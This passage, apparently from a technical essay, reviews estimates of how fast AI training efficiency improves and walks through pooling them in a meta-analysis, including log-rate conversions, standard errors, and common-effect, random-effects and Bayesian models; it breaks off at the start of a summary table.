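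Whitfill simulated both cases with the dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study, setting the true log rate at 0.45, or about 1.6× a year. The regression gave 0.165 (1.2×) when the correlation between software quality and data was 0.5, and 0.93 (2.5×) when it was −0.5. The size of these errors depends on how much software quality varies between laboratories, which Whitfill had to assume.

Some evidence suggests that the 2024 estimate is too high. Controlled experiments, in which researchers vary the amount of data but keep the software fixed, put $\beta$ at around 0.37, whereas the 2024 study estimated it at around 0.04. Since $\beta$ is in the denominator, the lower value would overstate the log rate about ninefold. Dividing the log rate for 3× a year by nine gives 0.12, or 1.13× a year.

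Using that figure as a correction would be a mistake. Whitfill calls it a first-pass argument, because the two values of $\beta$ could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the gap to the scale of the models in its data. The family method avoids part of the problem because software is the same within a family, but it depends on the few families for which developers have published enough information.

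### Training old and new designs side by side

Experiments avoid the selection problem because researchers decide how much compute each design gets. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) compared modern transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, with LSTMs, an older type that reads text one token at a time. Unlike *The Price of Progress*, which Gundlach also led, this paper concerns only training.

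Gundlach and colleagues began with a transformer of 3.6 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and replaced its newer components one at a time with older ones. Most of the newer components improved efficiency less than twofold. All the changes together, including the switch from an LSTM to a transformer, improved efficiency by 7.9×. The separate gains multiply to 21.7×, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for innovations they did not test, they could account for less than 100× at this scale, whereas the 2024 study implies a gain of about 22,000× between 2012 and 2023.

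To find the rest, they trained both designs on the same web text at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters for transformers and 20.5 million for LSTMs. The final experiments took three days on eight graphics processors, which is very little compute by commercial standards. For each design, they fitted a power law to the part of the loss that training can reduce. This part fell in proportion to $F^{-0.067}$ for LSTMs and $F^{-0.093}$ for transformers, where $F$ is training compute.

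Because the exponents differ, the gain from switching to transformers grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. The gain is proportional to the transformer's compute raised to the power $0.093/0.067 - 1$, or about 0.39, so each tenfold increase in that compute multiplies the gain by about 2.4.

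Gundlach and colleagues extended these curves to $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, the typical scale of notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to early transformers increases efficiency by a factor of 352. A later correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training data contributes a further factor of 3.7, and changes that help equally at every scale contribute about 2.6. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360×, or 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023. An earlier version of the paper gave 2.23× a year, the figure Epoch AI quotes.

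### Why there may be no single rate

If a new method saves the same fraction of compute at every scale, studies of different models can all estimate the same gain. If the fraction varies with scale, studies of models trained at different scales can get different results and still be right. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a developer who stayed at $10^{16}$ FLOP might have gained only about 20× from the same innovations. Over the same 11 years, that is 1.3× a year, compared with 2.1× for developers at the 2023 scale.

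The rate also depends on which older design serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of ever-larger transformers that all use a mixture of experts, a design that activates only part of the network for each token. Their efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year without any new invention, simply because the models get larger, while their gain over ordinary transformers of the same size stays at 2×, a growth rate of zero.

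The appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme example of compute growth being mistaken for algorithmic progress. Analysts usually assume capability is $C = A \times T$, where $T$ is training compute and $A$ is the quality of algorithms, and calculate $A$ as $C/T$. Suppose capability is actually $C = \min(A, T) \times T$, so that better algorithms help only when there is enough compute to exploit them. If algorithms are already ahead of compute, $C/T$ equals $T$. Compute for notable models has grown about 4.1× a year, so an analyst would record algorithmic progress of about 4.1× a year even if research had stopped, and would record none if compute stopped growing.

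The true rate may therefore differ between studies of small and large models, even with perfect data, and past rates are a poor guide to a future in which compute grows more slowly.

The main weakness of this evidence is extrapolation. Epoch AI points out that the experiments stop at around $10^{18}$ FLOP or below, while the conclusions concern training runs about five orders of magnitude larger. Over that range, a small error in the exponents can greatly change the estimated gain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×, or 1.8× to 2.6× a year. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than transformers, so a well-tuned LSTM might scale better than the one Gundlach and colleagues used.

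Even so, the direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The difference appeared within the range they tested, and an earlier study of speech models also found that transformers scaled better than LSTMs. The conclusion that small developers gained less from the move to transformers doesn't depend on the exact total.

### Better data

Neither LSTMs nor scale can explain all the recent gains. Epoch AI compares GPT-2, released in 2019, with DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years later. If training efficiency improved 10× a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, yet the two designs are fairly similar.

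Beren Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of the difference comes from better training data. Developers once trained on largely unfiltered web pages. They now carefully select and rewrite text, and generate synthetic data for the tasks they want a model to do. Millidge also saw signs that algorithms had begun to contribute more than they did in 2022 to 2024, through changes to network design and new ways to adjust a model's parameters during training.

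Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, compared how much better data and better recipes for building models improved training efficiency. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published recipe and a public collection of text. They trained small models on combinations of the two, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient.

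When Patel and Han compared the 2019 recipe and data with the 2025 recipe and data, they found a joint gain of 1.57× a year, or about 15× in total. As in the experiments with LSTMs, multiplying the separately measured gains would exaggerate progress, giving about 44×.

Patel and Han give several reasons why their rate is below the usual 3×. Some innovations help only in larger models, they did not test better tokenization methods, and other benchmarks would have favored different data. Data may also contribute less at the frontier. A small model has limited capacity, so it benefits greatly from carefully chosen text, while a large one can absorb more text of mixed quality. They suggest that better recipes were valuable mainly because they made very large training runs possible, which an experiment with small models cannot measure.

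Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on a large model's output, can also distort the estimates. Epoch AI's example is DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the larger model BERT with about 3% of its training compute. Analysts normally leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so they record a huge gain in efficiency. Distillation probably isn't the main reason for the high estimates in the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues, because they got 6× without models they knew to be distilled and about 5× with them. But companies often don't disclose distillation, so some of the remaining models may have benefited from it.

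### An expert's best guess

Epoch AI's 2026 review of this evidence gives a best guess of 10× a year for all training, including post-training, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×. On the natural log scale, the guess is 2.30 and the interval runs from 0.69 to 3.91. The review calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and warns that the guess might change from one day to the next.

The guess is an informal synthesis. Its author, who also worked on the 2024 and 2025 studies, chose a number after reading the estimates and considering their flaws. The main argument for fast progress is that different approaches all point to severalfold gains each year. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b does much better than GPT-3 on MMLU after a similar amount of training compute, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year. The guess is higher partly because it includes post-training, for which there are few data. Readers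 cannot see how much weight the author gave each study or how large the adjustments for data quality and scale were.

Formal pooling makes those choices visible but doesn't make them correct. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) combined three estimates of training efficiency with the 3.2× estimate in *The Price of Progress* for running open models. The pooled log rate was 0.92, or 2.5× a year, with a range from 1.5× to 7.5×. Epoch AI's central guess is above that range, partly because Tadepalli was estimating the efficiency of running AI systems and used the training estimates only as supporting evidence.

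The gap matters for Tadepalli's question of whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress without more compute or human researchers. One condition for this in the model is that the log rate of efficiency gains exceeds the growth rate of research staff, about 0.86 a year. A rate of 0.92 barely meets this condition, while Epoch AI's 2.30 would meet it easily.

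## Turning published figures into comparable inputs

A meta-analysis needs an estimate and its standard error from every study, both on a common scale. For AI trends the convenient scale is the annual log rate, but few studies report it. Published intervals may cover 80%, 90% or 95%, and some studies give no interval at all. The conversions take only a few lines of arithmetic, but several involve choices that can change a study's influence more than tenfold.

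### Why the log scale

Epoch AI's slowest and fastest price declines, 9× and 900× a year, average about 455× if the factors are averaged directly and 90× if their logarithms are averaged. The same two rates correspond to halving times of 3.79 and 1.22 months, which average 2.50 months, or a decline of about 28× a year.

The choice of scale changes how much each estimate affects the average. If yearly factors are averaged, 900× is so large that the slower decline of 9× barely affects the result. If halving times are averaged, the slower decline has the most influence because fast declines have similar halving times. Even a millionfold yearly fall has a halving time of 0.6 months, not far from the 1.22 months for 900×. On the log scale, equal distances mean equal ratios, so the average is 90×, ten times the lower factor and a tenth of the higher one.

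The choice of scale matters just as much in a real set of estimates. Ho and colleagues (2025) fitted lines to the most efficient training runs in ten bands of capability. The yearly gains were 2×, 2×, 3×, 5×, 10×, 10×, 20×, 40×, 300× and 400×. Averaging the factors gives 79×, and the two largest make up 88% of the total. Averaging the log rates gives 15×, and averaging the halving times gives 5×. The median is 10× on all three scales, so it is a useful check, but it ignores how precise each estimate is.

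Medical statisticians take logarithms for the same reason. *Choosing effect measures and computing estimates of effect* (Higgins, Li and Deeks, 2024), a chapter in the handbook of the medical review network Cochrane, gives the example of one result in which the odds of an event halve and another in which they double. The two should cancel out, but the ratios 0.5 and 2 average to 1.25. Their logarithms, −0.69 and 0.69, average to zero.

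Log rates also add when separate gains multiply. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated one rate for how efficiently models use parameters and another for how efficiently they use data. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times data, so the log rate for compute is the sum of the two. If the parameters needed halve every 24 months and the data needed halve every 12, the log rates are 0.35 and 0.69 per year. They add to 1.04 per year, which is a halving time of 8 months.

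Halving times are unusable when a study cannot rule out zero progress. As the log rate approaches zero, the halving time goes to infinity, and a slightly negative rate gives a large negative halving time. When Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues removed all transformers from their data, they got a halving time of 8.8 months with a 95% interval from −30.6 to 34.8 months. Taken literally, this interval includes infinitely fast progress and excludes zero progress, the opposite of what a noisy estimate of a rate near zero should imply.

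Some questions call for a different average, such as how much one company's total bill falls. If the company spends equal amounts on a task that gets 9× cheaper and one that gets 900× cheaper, its bill falls 18-fold. A meta-analysis instead estimates a typical rate, and most of the studies fit a straight line to log prices or log compute, so their slopes are already log rates.

### Converting the estimate

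Most published figures come in one of four forms.

| Published form | Annual log rate | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fall by a fraction $p$, with $m$ periods a year | $-m\ln(1-p)$ | 47% a quarter: 2.54, or 12.7× |
| Halving time of $T$ months | $8.32/T$ | 8 months: 1.04, or 2.8× |
| Fall from $A$ to $B$ in $t$ years | $\ln(A/B)/t$ | $50,000 to $296 in two years: 2.56, or 13× |
| Fall of $n$ orders of magnitude a year | $2.30\,n$ | one order of magnitude: 2.30, or 10× |

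The first example is the quarterly fall that Roodman reports. Multiplying it by four would give an impossible yearly fall of 188%. Rounding explains the gap between 12.7× and the published 13×. The third example, a hypothetical car whose price falls as fast as AI's, comes from Roodman and Bye.

Dividing by $t$ is risky when $t$ is small. Ho and colleagues point out that GPT-5 appeared about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used around a fifth of the training compute. That converts to a yearly rate of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million-fold. A small $t$ also magnifies errors in the data. If the ratio of two compute estimates is wrong by a factor of two, the error in the log rate is 0.35 when the models are two years apart and 8.3 when they are one month apart.

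### Standard errors from intervals

With bell-curve errors, the full width of a 95% interval is twice 1.96, or 3.92, standard errors. For an annual factor with lower limit $L$ and upper limit $U$,

$$\text{SE} = \frac{\ln U - \ln L}{3.92}.$$

Higgins and colleagues give a divisor of 3.29 for 90% intervals, and the divisor for 80% intervals is 2.56. These divisors assume a fairly large sample. A line fitted through six prices has only four degrees of freedom, so its 95% interval should be about 5.55 standard errors wide, and dividing that width by 3.92 would make the standard error 42% too large.

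The 2024 study of language models has an interval from 1.5× to 64×, and the natural logarithms of these limits are 0.41 and 4.16. Dividing their difference, 3.75, by 3.92 gives a standard error of 0.96. If a study reports halving times, the upper and lower limits switch when converted to rates, because the longest halving time gives the lowest rate.

The appendix to Epoch AI's review lists five estimates of yearly gains in training efficiency that analysts can convert this way. The last column gives each interval's midpoint on the log scale, converted back to a factor.

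| Estimate | Published factor and interval | Log rate | Standard error | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 3× (95%: 1.5× to 64×) | 1.10 | 0.96 | 9.8× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 6× (95%: 2× to 50×) | 1.79 | 0.82 | 10× |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least squares | 20× (95%: 7× to 40×) | 3.00 | 0.44 | 16.7× |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3× (95%: 2× to 40×) | 1.10 | 0.76 | 8.9× |
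| Scher, 2025 | 20× (80%: 2× to 200×) | 3.00 | 1.80 | 20× |

An interval's percentage is easy to overlook. Mistaking Scher's 80% interval for a 95% one would reduce the standard error from 1.80 to 1.17 and, in the simplest kind of pooling, multiply Scher's weight by 2.3.

These inputs are also only as exact as the rounded figures behind them. Epoch AI's rounding lowers the log rate of Whitfill and colleagues from 1.27 to 1.10 but leaves the standard error almost unchanged. A figure of 20× given to one significant digit could be anything from 15× to 25×, a range of 0.51 on the log scale, which is wider than the standard error of the least-squares estimate. A careful analyst would take unrounded values from the original papers.

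### Lopsided intervals

The standard error formula places each estimate at the midpoint of its interval on a log scale, but only one of the five estimates, Scher's, is there. The midpoint is $\sqrt{L \times U}$, which for the 2024 study is $\sqrt{1.5 \times 64}$, or 9.8×, more than three times the published estimate.

A bell curve on a log scale, defined by one center and one standard error, cannot match both the published estimate of 3× and its interval of 1.5× to 64×. If the curve is centered on 3× with a standard error of 0.96, its 95% range runs from about 0.5× to 20×. That implies a 13% chance that training became less efficient and nearly rules out rates between 20× and 64×. Centering the curve on 9.8× reproduces the interval but puts 3× at only the 11th percentile.

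The published value is the better default because it is the result the researchers obtained, and the log rates in the table are based on it. The midpoints are useful for a second run. They differ from the published values in four of the five cases and are higher in three of those, so the second run would give a higher average.

The lopsidedness comes from the way these studies calculate their results, and taking logarithms does not remove it. Whitfill and colleagues, for example, divide by $\gamma$, their estimate of how much extra compute helps. If the true $\gamma$ is a third lower than estimated, the quotient rises by half, but if it is a third higher, the quotient falls by only a quarter. Symmetrical uncertainty about $\gamma$ therefore produces a long upper tail in the log rate, and the upper side of their interval is about four times as long as the lower side. The interval comes from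 10,000 simulated results. An analyst with access to those results could use the whole skewed distribution in a Bayesian model instead of approximating it with a normal distribution.

### Ranges that do not measure sampling error

The interval for the main 2025 result, 2× to 50×, is built from the ends of separate confidence intervals that Ho and colleagues calculated for each family of Llama models: 2× to 10× for the first, 1× to 10× for Llama 2 and 7× to 50× for Llama 3.1. Their text gives the overall range as 1× to 50×, which would raise the standard error from 0.82 to 1.00. Nobody knows how often a range built this way contains the true value, so dividing its width by 3.92 is only a rough convention.

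Using one family's interval would be worse, because each interval includes uncertainty about how fast software quality rose but none about $k$, the effect of extra compute on capability. Ho and colleagues name $k$ as a major source of their uncertainty, and only the differences between families reflect the uncertainty about $k$.

Scher's interval is a personal judgment, made after looking at the fitted slopes and the earlier literature. It allows for problems that a regression's standard error omits, such as a poor choice of benchmark or a mistaken method, and it would not necessarily shrink if Scher collected data on twice as many models. The formula still converts it to a standard error of 1.80. Weighting by published precision therefore gives less weight to researchers who include such doubts in their intervals. The least-squares estimate, with a standard error of 0.44, gets about 16 times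 as much weight as Scher's, even though Ho and colleagues put it in an appendix and warned that it can hardly separate better algorithms from growing compute.

One remedy is to add an allowance for such doubts to every study's variance, but the size of the allowance is a judgment. For a serious analysis, it is simpler to leave Scher's guess out of the pool and compare it with the pooled result afterwards. This also avoids counting some of the other estimates twice, since Scher had already taken them into account.

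### One study with several intervals

The 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues has appeared with two different 95% intervals around the same halving time of about 8 months. The preprint's abstract gives 5 to 14 months, while the later conference version gives 2 to 22. The standard error is 0.27 using the first interval and 0.96 using the second, so an analyst who used the preprint's interval would give the study about 12 times as much weight as one who used the later interval.

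Epoch AI explains that the researchers recalculated the interval with updated data. The results in the two versions suggest a second, larger reason.

| Version | Equations used | Halving time in months | Annual factor | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint | preferred one | 8.4 (95%: 4.5 to 14.3) | 2.7× | 0.32 |
| Preprint | best ten combined | 7.8 (95%: 1.5 to 17.6) | 2.9× | 1.29 |
| Proceedings | preferred one | 6.1 (90%: 3.3 to 11.3) | 3.9× | 0.54 |
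| Proceedings | all combined | 7.5 (95%: 1.7 to 22.5) | 3.0× | 1.15 |

The preprint's headline interval matches the result from the preferred equation, while the later, wider one matches the result from all the equations combined. The later interval therefore includes uncertainty about which equation is right. The preprint already contained an equally wide interval further down. For the preferred equation alone, the standard error rose only from 0.32 to 0.54.

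The wider interval reflects the uncertainty better, since several equations predicted the data about equally well. But it also makes the study hard to compare with others that report uncertainty for a single equation, because the study will look less precise just for having tested more equations.

It is also unclear whether this is a 90% or 95% interval. The abstract in the proceedings gives a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, but the main text gives a 95% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months, and Epoch AI's table also uses 95%. The main text is more specific, so 95% is probably right. With the 90% label, the standard error would be 1.14 and the study would lose about 30% of its weight. Rounding matters too, because 2 months corresponds to 64× a year and 1.7 months to 133×.

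### Studies that report no uncertainty

Appenzeller's estimate that prices fell tenfold a year comes without an interval. An analyst can sometimes work out a missing standard error from other results. If a study gives an exact P value, the analyst can look up the corresponding number of standard errors, $Z$, and divide the estimate by it. The P value is the probability that a trend at least as strong would arise by chance if there were no real trend. Higgins and colleagues give the example of P = 0.008, for which $Z$ is 2.652. A tenfold annual decline is 2.30 on the natural log scale, so with that P value its standard error would be 2.30/2.652, or 0.87. If the study reports only that P is below 0.05, Cochrane suggests using 0.05 as a cautious substitute, which gives a standard error of 1.17.

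For a straight line fitted to $n$ log prices, the share of variation that the line explains, $R^2$, is enough:

$$\text{SE} = r\sqrt{\frac{1-R^2}{R^2\,(n-2)}}.$$

With six prices, an $R^2$ of 0.9 and a decline of 10× a year, the standard error of the slope is 0.38 in natural log units. This is probably too low for a threshold study, because each price has to undercut the previous record, so the points are not independent. When the prices are public, refitting the line with different models left out gives a better estimate of the slope's uncertainty.

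Without any of this information, filling the gap with a plausible standard error can change the result substantially, because most methods of meta-analysis are, as Cochrane puts it, "variations on a weighted average", and the standard error sets the weight. Suppose an analyst pooled Appenzeller's 10× with the 5.3× (standard error 0.47) that Gundlach and colleagues found on GPQA Diamond, ignoring that the first concerns prices per token and the second the cost of a whole benchmark. If the analyst gave Appenzeller's figure a standard error of 0.2, the weighted average would be 9.1×. With a standard error of 1.0, it would be 6.0×.

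Borrowing a standard error from similar studies is more defensible if the analyst says so and repeats the calculation with smaller and larger values. If the pooled result changes much, the figure belongs in a list beside it, without a weight. Anthropic's estimate that post-training becomes 3× more efficient a year also belongs in that list, because Epoch AI describes it as informal and unexplained. Epoch AI's appendix also lists gains of 5× to 30× from individual post-training techniques and roughly 10× from early reasoning models. These are one-time improvements with no period attached, so they can't be converted to annual log rates and need to stay out of the pooled result.

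## Common-effect and random-effects models

The appendix to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* has five estimates of training efficiency, with published values from 3× to 20× a year. Each now has a log rate and a standard error. Before averaging them, an analyst has to decide whether they all estimate the same true rate. In the common-effect model, they do, and their results differ only because of sampling error. In the random-effects model, each study has its own true rate, and the analyst estimates the center and spread of those rates.

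For these five estimates, the common-effect model gives a mean of 9.6× a year and the random-effects model gives 7.5×. The intervals differ more than the means, and the choice of inputs matters more than the choice of model.

### What each model assumes

Let $y_i$ be the log rate from study $i$ and $v_i$ its variance, the square of its standard error. The common-effect model is

$$y_i \sim N(\mu, v_i),$$

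which means that each estimate comes from a bell curve centered on the same true rate $\mu$. The pooled mean and its standard error are

$$\hat\mu = \frac{\sum w_i y_i}{\sum w_i}, \qquad \text{SE}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{v_i}.$$

If the model is right, these weights give the smallest standard error of any unbiased weighted average. The standard error depends only on the variances $v_i$, so it would be the same whether the five estimates were identical or very different. Stevens (2026), in *The applicability to systematic reviews of common effect, random effects*, describes this as a weakness of the common-effect method.

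The random-effects model adds a second layer:

$$y_i \sim N(\theta_i, v_i), \qquad \theta_i \sim N(\mu, \tau^2).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the true rate in study $i$, $\mu$ is now the average of the true rates, and $\tau^2$ is the between-study variance. An estimate can miss $\mu$ because of sampling error or because its own true rate is different, so its total variance is $v_i + \tau^2$. The formulas for the mean and standard error stay the same, but the weights become

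$$w_i^* = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}.$$

If $\tau^2$ is zero, the two models are identical. As $\tau^2$ grows relative to the differences between the $v_i$, the random-effects weights become more equal.

Many textbooks call the common-effect model "fixed-effect" and advise against it unless the true effects are identical. Rice, Higgins and Lumley (2018), in *A re-evaluation of fixed-effect(s) meta-analysis*, argue that its formula, the inverse-variance mean, is also justified when the true effects differ and the analyst assumes nothing about how. The mean then estimates a weighted average of the true effects in the studies being combined. They call this the fixed-effects model, in the plural, to distinguish it from the common-effect model. Its mean describes only those studies and gives no basis for predicting the effect in a new one.

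Their example is a genetic study of blood pressure in six groups of people. The effect of a gene variant seemed to differ between the groups, but the average effect across all participants is still worth knowing. The two formulas gave almost the same mean, but the random-effects variance was more than twice as large.

### The common-effect mean

The table shows the inputs from the previous section and each estimate's share of the weight under both models. The last column uses a $\tau^2$ of 0.48, derived in the next step.

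| Estimate | Log rate | Variance $v$ | $1/v$ | Common-effect share | Random-effects share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others, 2024 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.09 | 11% | 17% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, main result | 1.79 | 0.67 | 1.48 | 15% | 20% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025, least squares | 3.00 | 0.20 | 5.06 | 52% | 35% |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 1.10 | 0.58 | 1.71 | 18% | 22% |
| Scher, 2025 | 3.00 | 3.23 | 0.31 | 3% | 6% |

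The weights sum to 9.65 and the weighted log rates sum to 21.82, so the mean log rate is 21.82/9.65 = 2.26, or 9.6× a year. Its standard error is $1/\sqrt{9.65} = 0.32$, so the 95% interval runs from 1.63 to 2.89 on the log scale, or from 5.1× to 18× a year.

One estimate, the least-squares result of 20×, has more than half the weight. Four of the five published values (the two at 3× and the two at 20×) lie outside the interval. The individual estimates have large errors, so this doesn't refute the common-effect model, but the pooled result has less stated uncertainty than almost any of the studies it combines.

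### Estimating the between-study variance

The usual starting point for $\tau^2$ is Cochran's $Q$, the weighted sum of squared distances from the common-effect mean:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \hat\mu)^2.$$

If all $k$ studies share one true rate, $Q$ should be about $k - 1$, which is 4 here. The five estimates give a $Q$ of 7.0, of which the least-squares result contributes 2.7 and the result from Whitfill and colleagues 2.3. A $Q$ of at least 7.0 would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the excess is at most weak evidence that the true rates differ.

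The DerSimonian–Laird method, named after the two statisticians who published it in 1986, converts the excess into an estimate of $\tau^2$. The first step is to split $Q$ into two parts:

$$Q = \sum w_i (y_i - \mu)^2 - \Big(\sum w_i\Big)(\hat\mu - \mu)^2.$$

Under the random-effects model, $(y_i - \mu)^2$ averages $v_i + \tau^2$. Since $w_i v_i = 1$, the first part averages $k + \tau^2 \sum w_i$. The second part averages $1 + \tau^2 \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i$. Subtracting gives the expected value of $Q$:

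$$E(Q) = (k-1) + \tau^2\left(\sum w_i - \frac{\sum w_i^2}{\sum w_i}\right).$$

Replacing $E(Q)$ with the observed $Q$ and solving for $\tau^2$ gives

$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{Q - (k-1)}{\sum w_i - \sum w_i^2 / \sum w_i}.$$

In the example this is $(7.01 - 4)/(9.65 - 3.31)$, or 0.48. The square root of 0.48 is 0.69, and $e^{0.69}$ is 2.0, so true rates one standard deviation apart would differ by a factor of two. If $Q$ is less than $k-1$, the formula gives a negative variance, which analysts replace with zero.

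DerSimonian–Laird needs only a calculator, which partly explains its popularity. But it weights the squared distances by $1/v_i$, so a single precise study can dominate the estimate of $\tau^2$ as well as the mean. The Paule–Mandel method uses the random-effects weights instead. It tries different values of $\tau^2$, recalculating the mean each time, until $\sum w_i^*(y_i - \hat\mu)^2$ equals $k-1$. For the five estimates, this happens at 0.28. Restricted maximum likelihood (REML) relies more heavily on the bell curves. It finds the $\tau^2$ that makes the observed differences between the estimates most probable, allowing for the fact that the mean comes from the same data, and gives 0.51.

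Statisticians have not agreed on the best estimator of $\tau^2$. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the Cochrane handbook, report that several simulation studies favored Paule–Mandel and that a later, comprehensive one favored REML, though not in every case. Cochrane's software offered only DerSimonian–Laird until 2024 and now uses REML by default. According to *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, a 2026 tutorial, DerSimonian–Laird tends to underestimate $\tau^2$ when there are fewer than about ten studies.

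None of these methods can estimate $\tau^2$ well from five studies, each with its own sampling error. A standard 95% interval for $\tau^2$ contains every value for which the weighted sum of squares is neither surprisingly large nor surprisingly small. For the five estimates, the interval runs from 0, where all the studies share one true rate, to about 6.4, where true rates one standard deviation apart differ more than tenfold.

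The DerSimonian–Laird $\tau^2$ is also sensitive to small changes in the inputs. It falls from 0.48 to 0.38 with the unrounded result from Whitfill and colleagues, a log rate of 1.265 with an interval from 0.667 to 3.614.

### The random-effects mean

Adding 0.48 to every variance reduces the least-squares result's weight from 52% to 35% and doubles Scher's from 3% to 6%. The mean falls to 2.02 on the log scale, or 7.5× a year, because the estimates that gain the most weight are mostly the lower ones. The standard error rises to 0.48, and the 95% interval runs from 2.9× to 19×.

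The mean depends little on $\tau^2$. Paule–Mandel gives 7.9× (3.4× to 18×) and REML gives 7.5× (2.8× to 20×), and the mean stays between about 7.0× and 9.6× for any value of $\tau^2$. Deeks and colleagues describe the same pattern in medicine, where the choice of estimator can greatly change the estimated heterogeneity but seldom changes the summary estimate much.

The interval from 2.9× to 19× describes uncertainty about the average of the true rates. The rates themselves may vary much more widely, so a forecast for a new case needs a prediction interval.

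### The Hartung–Knapp correction

The usual random-effects interval treats the estimate of $\tau^2$ as exact, so it is often too narrow when there are few studies. IntHout, Ioannidis and Borm (2014), in *The Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman method for random effects meta-analysis is straightforward*, found that the standard DerSimonian–Laird approach often gives the wrong rate of false positives. They recommended a correction devised independently by Hartung and Knapp and by Sidik and Jonkman.

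The correction changes the interval in two ways but leaves the mean alone. First, it compares the actual scatter of the estimates with the scatter that the model predicts:

$$q = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum w_i^* (y_i - \hat\mu)^2.$$

The analyst multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{q}$, which widens the interval if the estimates are more scattered than expected and narrows it if they are less scattered. The analyst also replaces the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one from Student's $t$ distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom, to account for estimating the scatter from few studies. With five studies, the multiplier is 2.78.

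van Aert and Jackson (2019), in *A new justification of the Hartung‐Knapp method for random‐effects meta‐analysis*, show that the result is the same as that of an ordinary weighted regression with nothing in it but an intercept. The weights then need to be right only relative to one another, because the regression estimates the overall amount of scatter from the data.

In the example, $q$ is 0.78 and its square root is 0.88, so the standard error shrinks from 0.48 to 0.43. The larger multiplier more than offsets this, and the interval widens to 2.3× to 25×.

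The $q$ here is below 1, which is a warning sign. Röver, Knapp and Friede (2015), in *Hartung-Knapp-Sidik-Jonkman approach and its modification*, point out that $q$ can be arbitrarily small by chance. With five studies, a $q$ below about 0.5 makes the "corrected" interval narrower than the ordinary one. They simulated meta-analyses of 2 to 11 studies, with 10,000 runs for each combination of settings. The correction worked very well when all studies were equally precise, but when some were ten times as large as others, the intervals missed the true value too often, especially if there were few studies.

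A simple modification sets $q$ to 1 whenever it would fall below 1. Röver and colleagues recommend this when studies are few and their standard errors vary. In the example, the standard errors vary fourfold, from 0.44 to 1.80, and the modified interval is 2.0× to 29×. Because Paule–Mandel chooses $\tau^2$ so that $q$ equals 1, its corrected interval is 2.4× to 26× with or without the modification.

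The correction can also make the interval too wide to be useful. This often happens with only two studies, because the multiplier is then 12.71. Deeks and colleagues therefore suggest calculating both the ordinary and corrected intervals when there are two or three studies.

### A Bayesian alternative

All of these methods use a single value of $\tau^2$ and adjust, to varying degrees, for the uncertainty in it. A Bayesian analysis instead averages the pooled result over the possible values of $\tau$, weighting each by its probability given the five estimates. To get these probabilities, the analyst starts with a prior, a probability distribution that describes what spread is believable before seeing the data, and updates it with the estimates.

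A weakly informative prior rules out absurd values and otherwise leaves as much as possible to the data. One choice for $\tau$ is a half-normal distribution with a scale of 1, the positive half of a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It gives $\tau$ a 95% probability of being below 1.96, the value at which true rates one standard deviation apart differ about sevenfold. Few people who study AI progress would expect a larger typical spread. The prior for the mean can be flat, favoring no rate over any other.

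With these priors, the five estimates give a median of 8.0× a year and a 95% credible interval from 2.5× to 22×. Given the model and the priors, there is a 95% probability that the mean lies in this interval. Many readers wrongly interpret an ordinary confidence interval the same way.

The drawback is that, with only five studies, the result still depends on the prior. Halving the prior's scale to 0.5 changes the result to 8.4×, with an interval from 3.3× to 19×. Röver and colleagues suggest that Bayesian methods and outside evidence about heterogeneity may help when studies are few. Medical researchers can base a prior for $\tau$ on thousands of earlier meta-analyses, but no comparable archive exists for AI trends, so it is better to report the results for several priors.

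### When the inputs matter more than the model

All results so far use the published value of each estimate. The interval midpoints from the previous section are a defensible but less natural alternative.

With the same weights, the common-effect mean of the midpoints is 13× a year, with an interval from 7.0× to 25×. $Q$ falls from 7.0 to 0.8, which is below its 4 degrees of freedom, so the DerSimonian–Laird estimate of $\tau^2$ is zero and the random-effects mean is also 13×. With the original inputs, switching from the common-effect to the random-effects model lowers the mean from 9.6× to 7.5×. Using midpoints in the random-effects model raises it from 7.5× to 13×, even though both sets of inputs come from the same five published intervals.

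The midpoints also show that the Hartung–Knapp correction can make an interval too narrow. With a $Q$ of 0.8 and four degrees of freedom, $q$ is only 0.2, and the corrected interval is 8.8× to 20×. This is narrower than the common-effect interval, which doesn't allow for differences between studies. The modified correction gives 5.4× to 32×.

| Method | $\tau^2$ | Mean or median | 95% interval |
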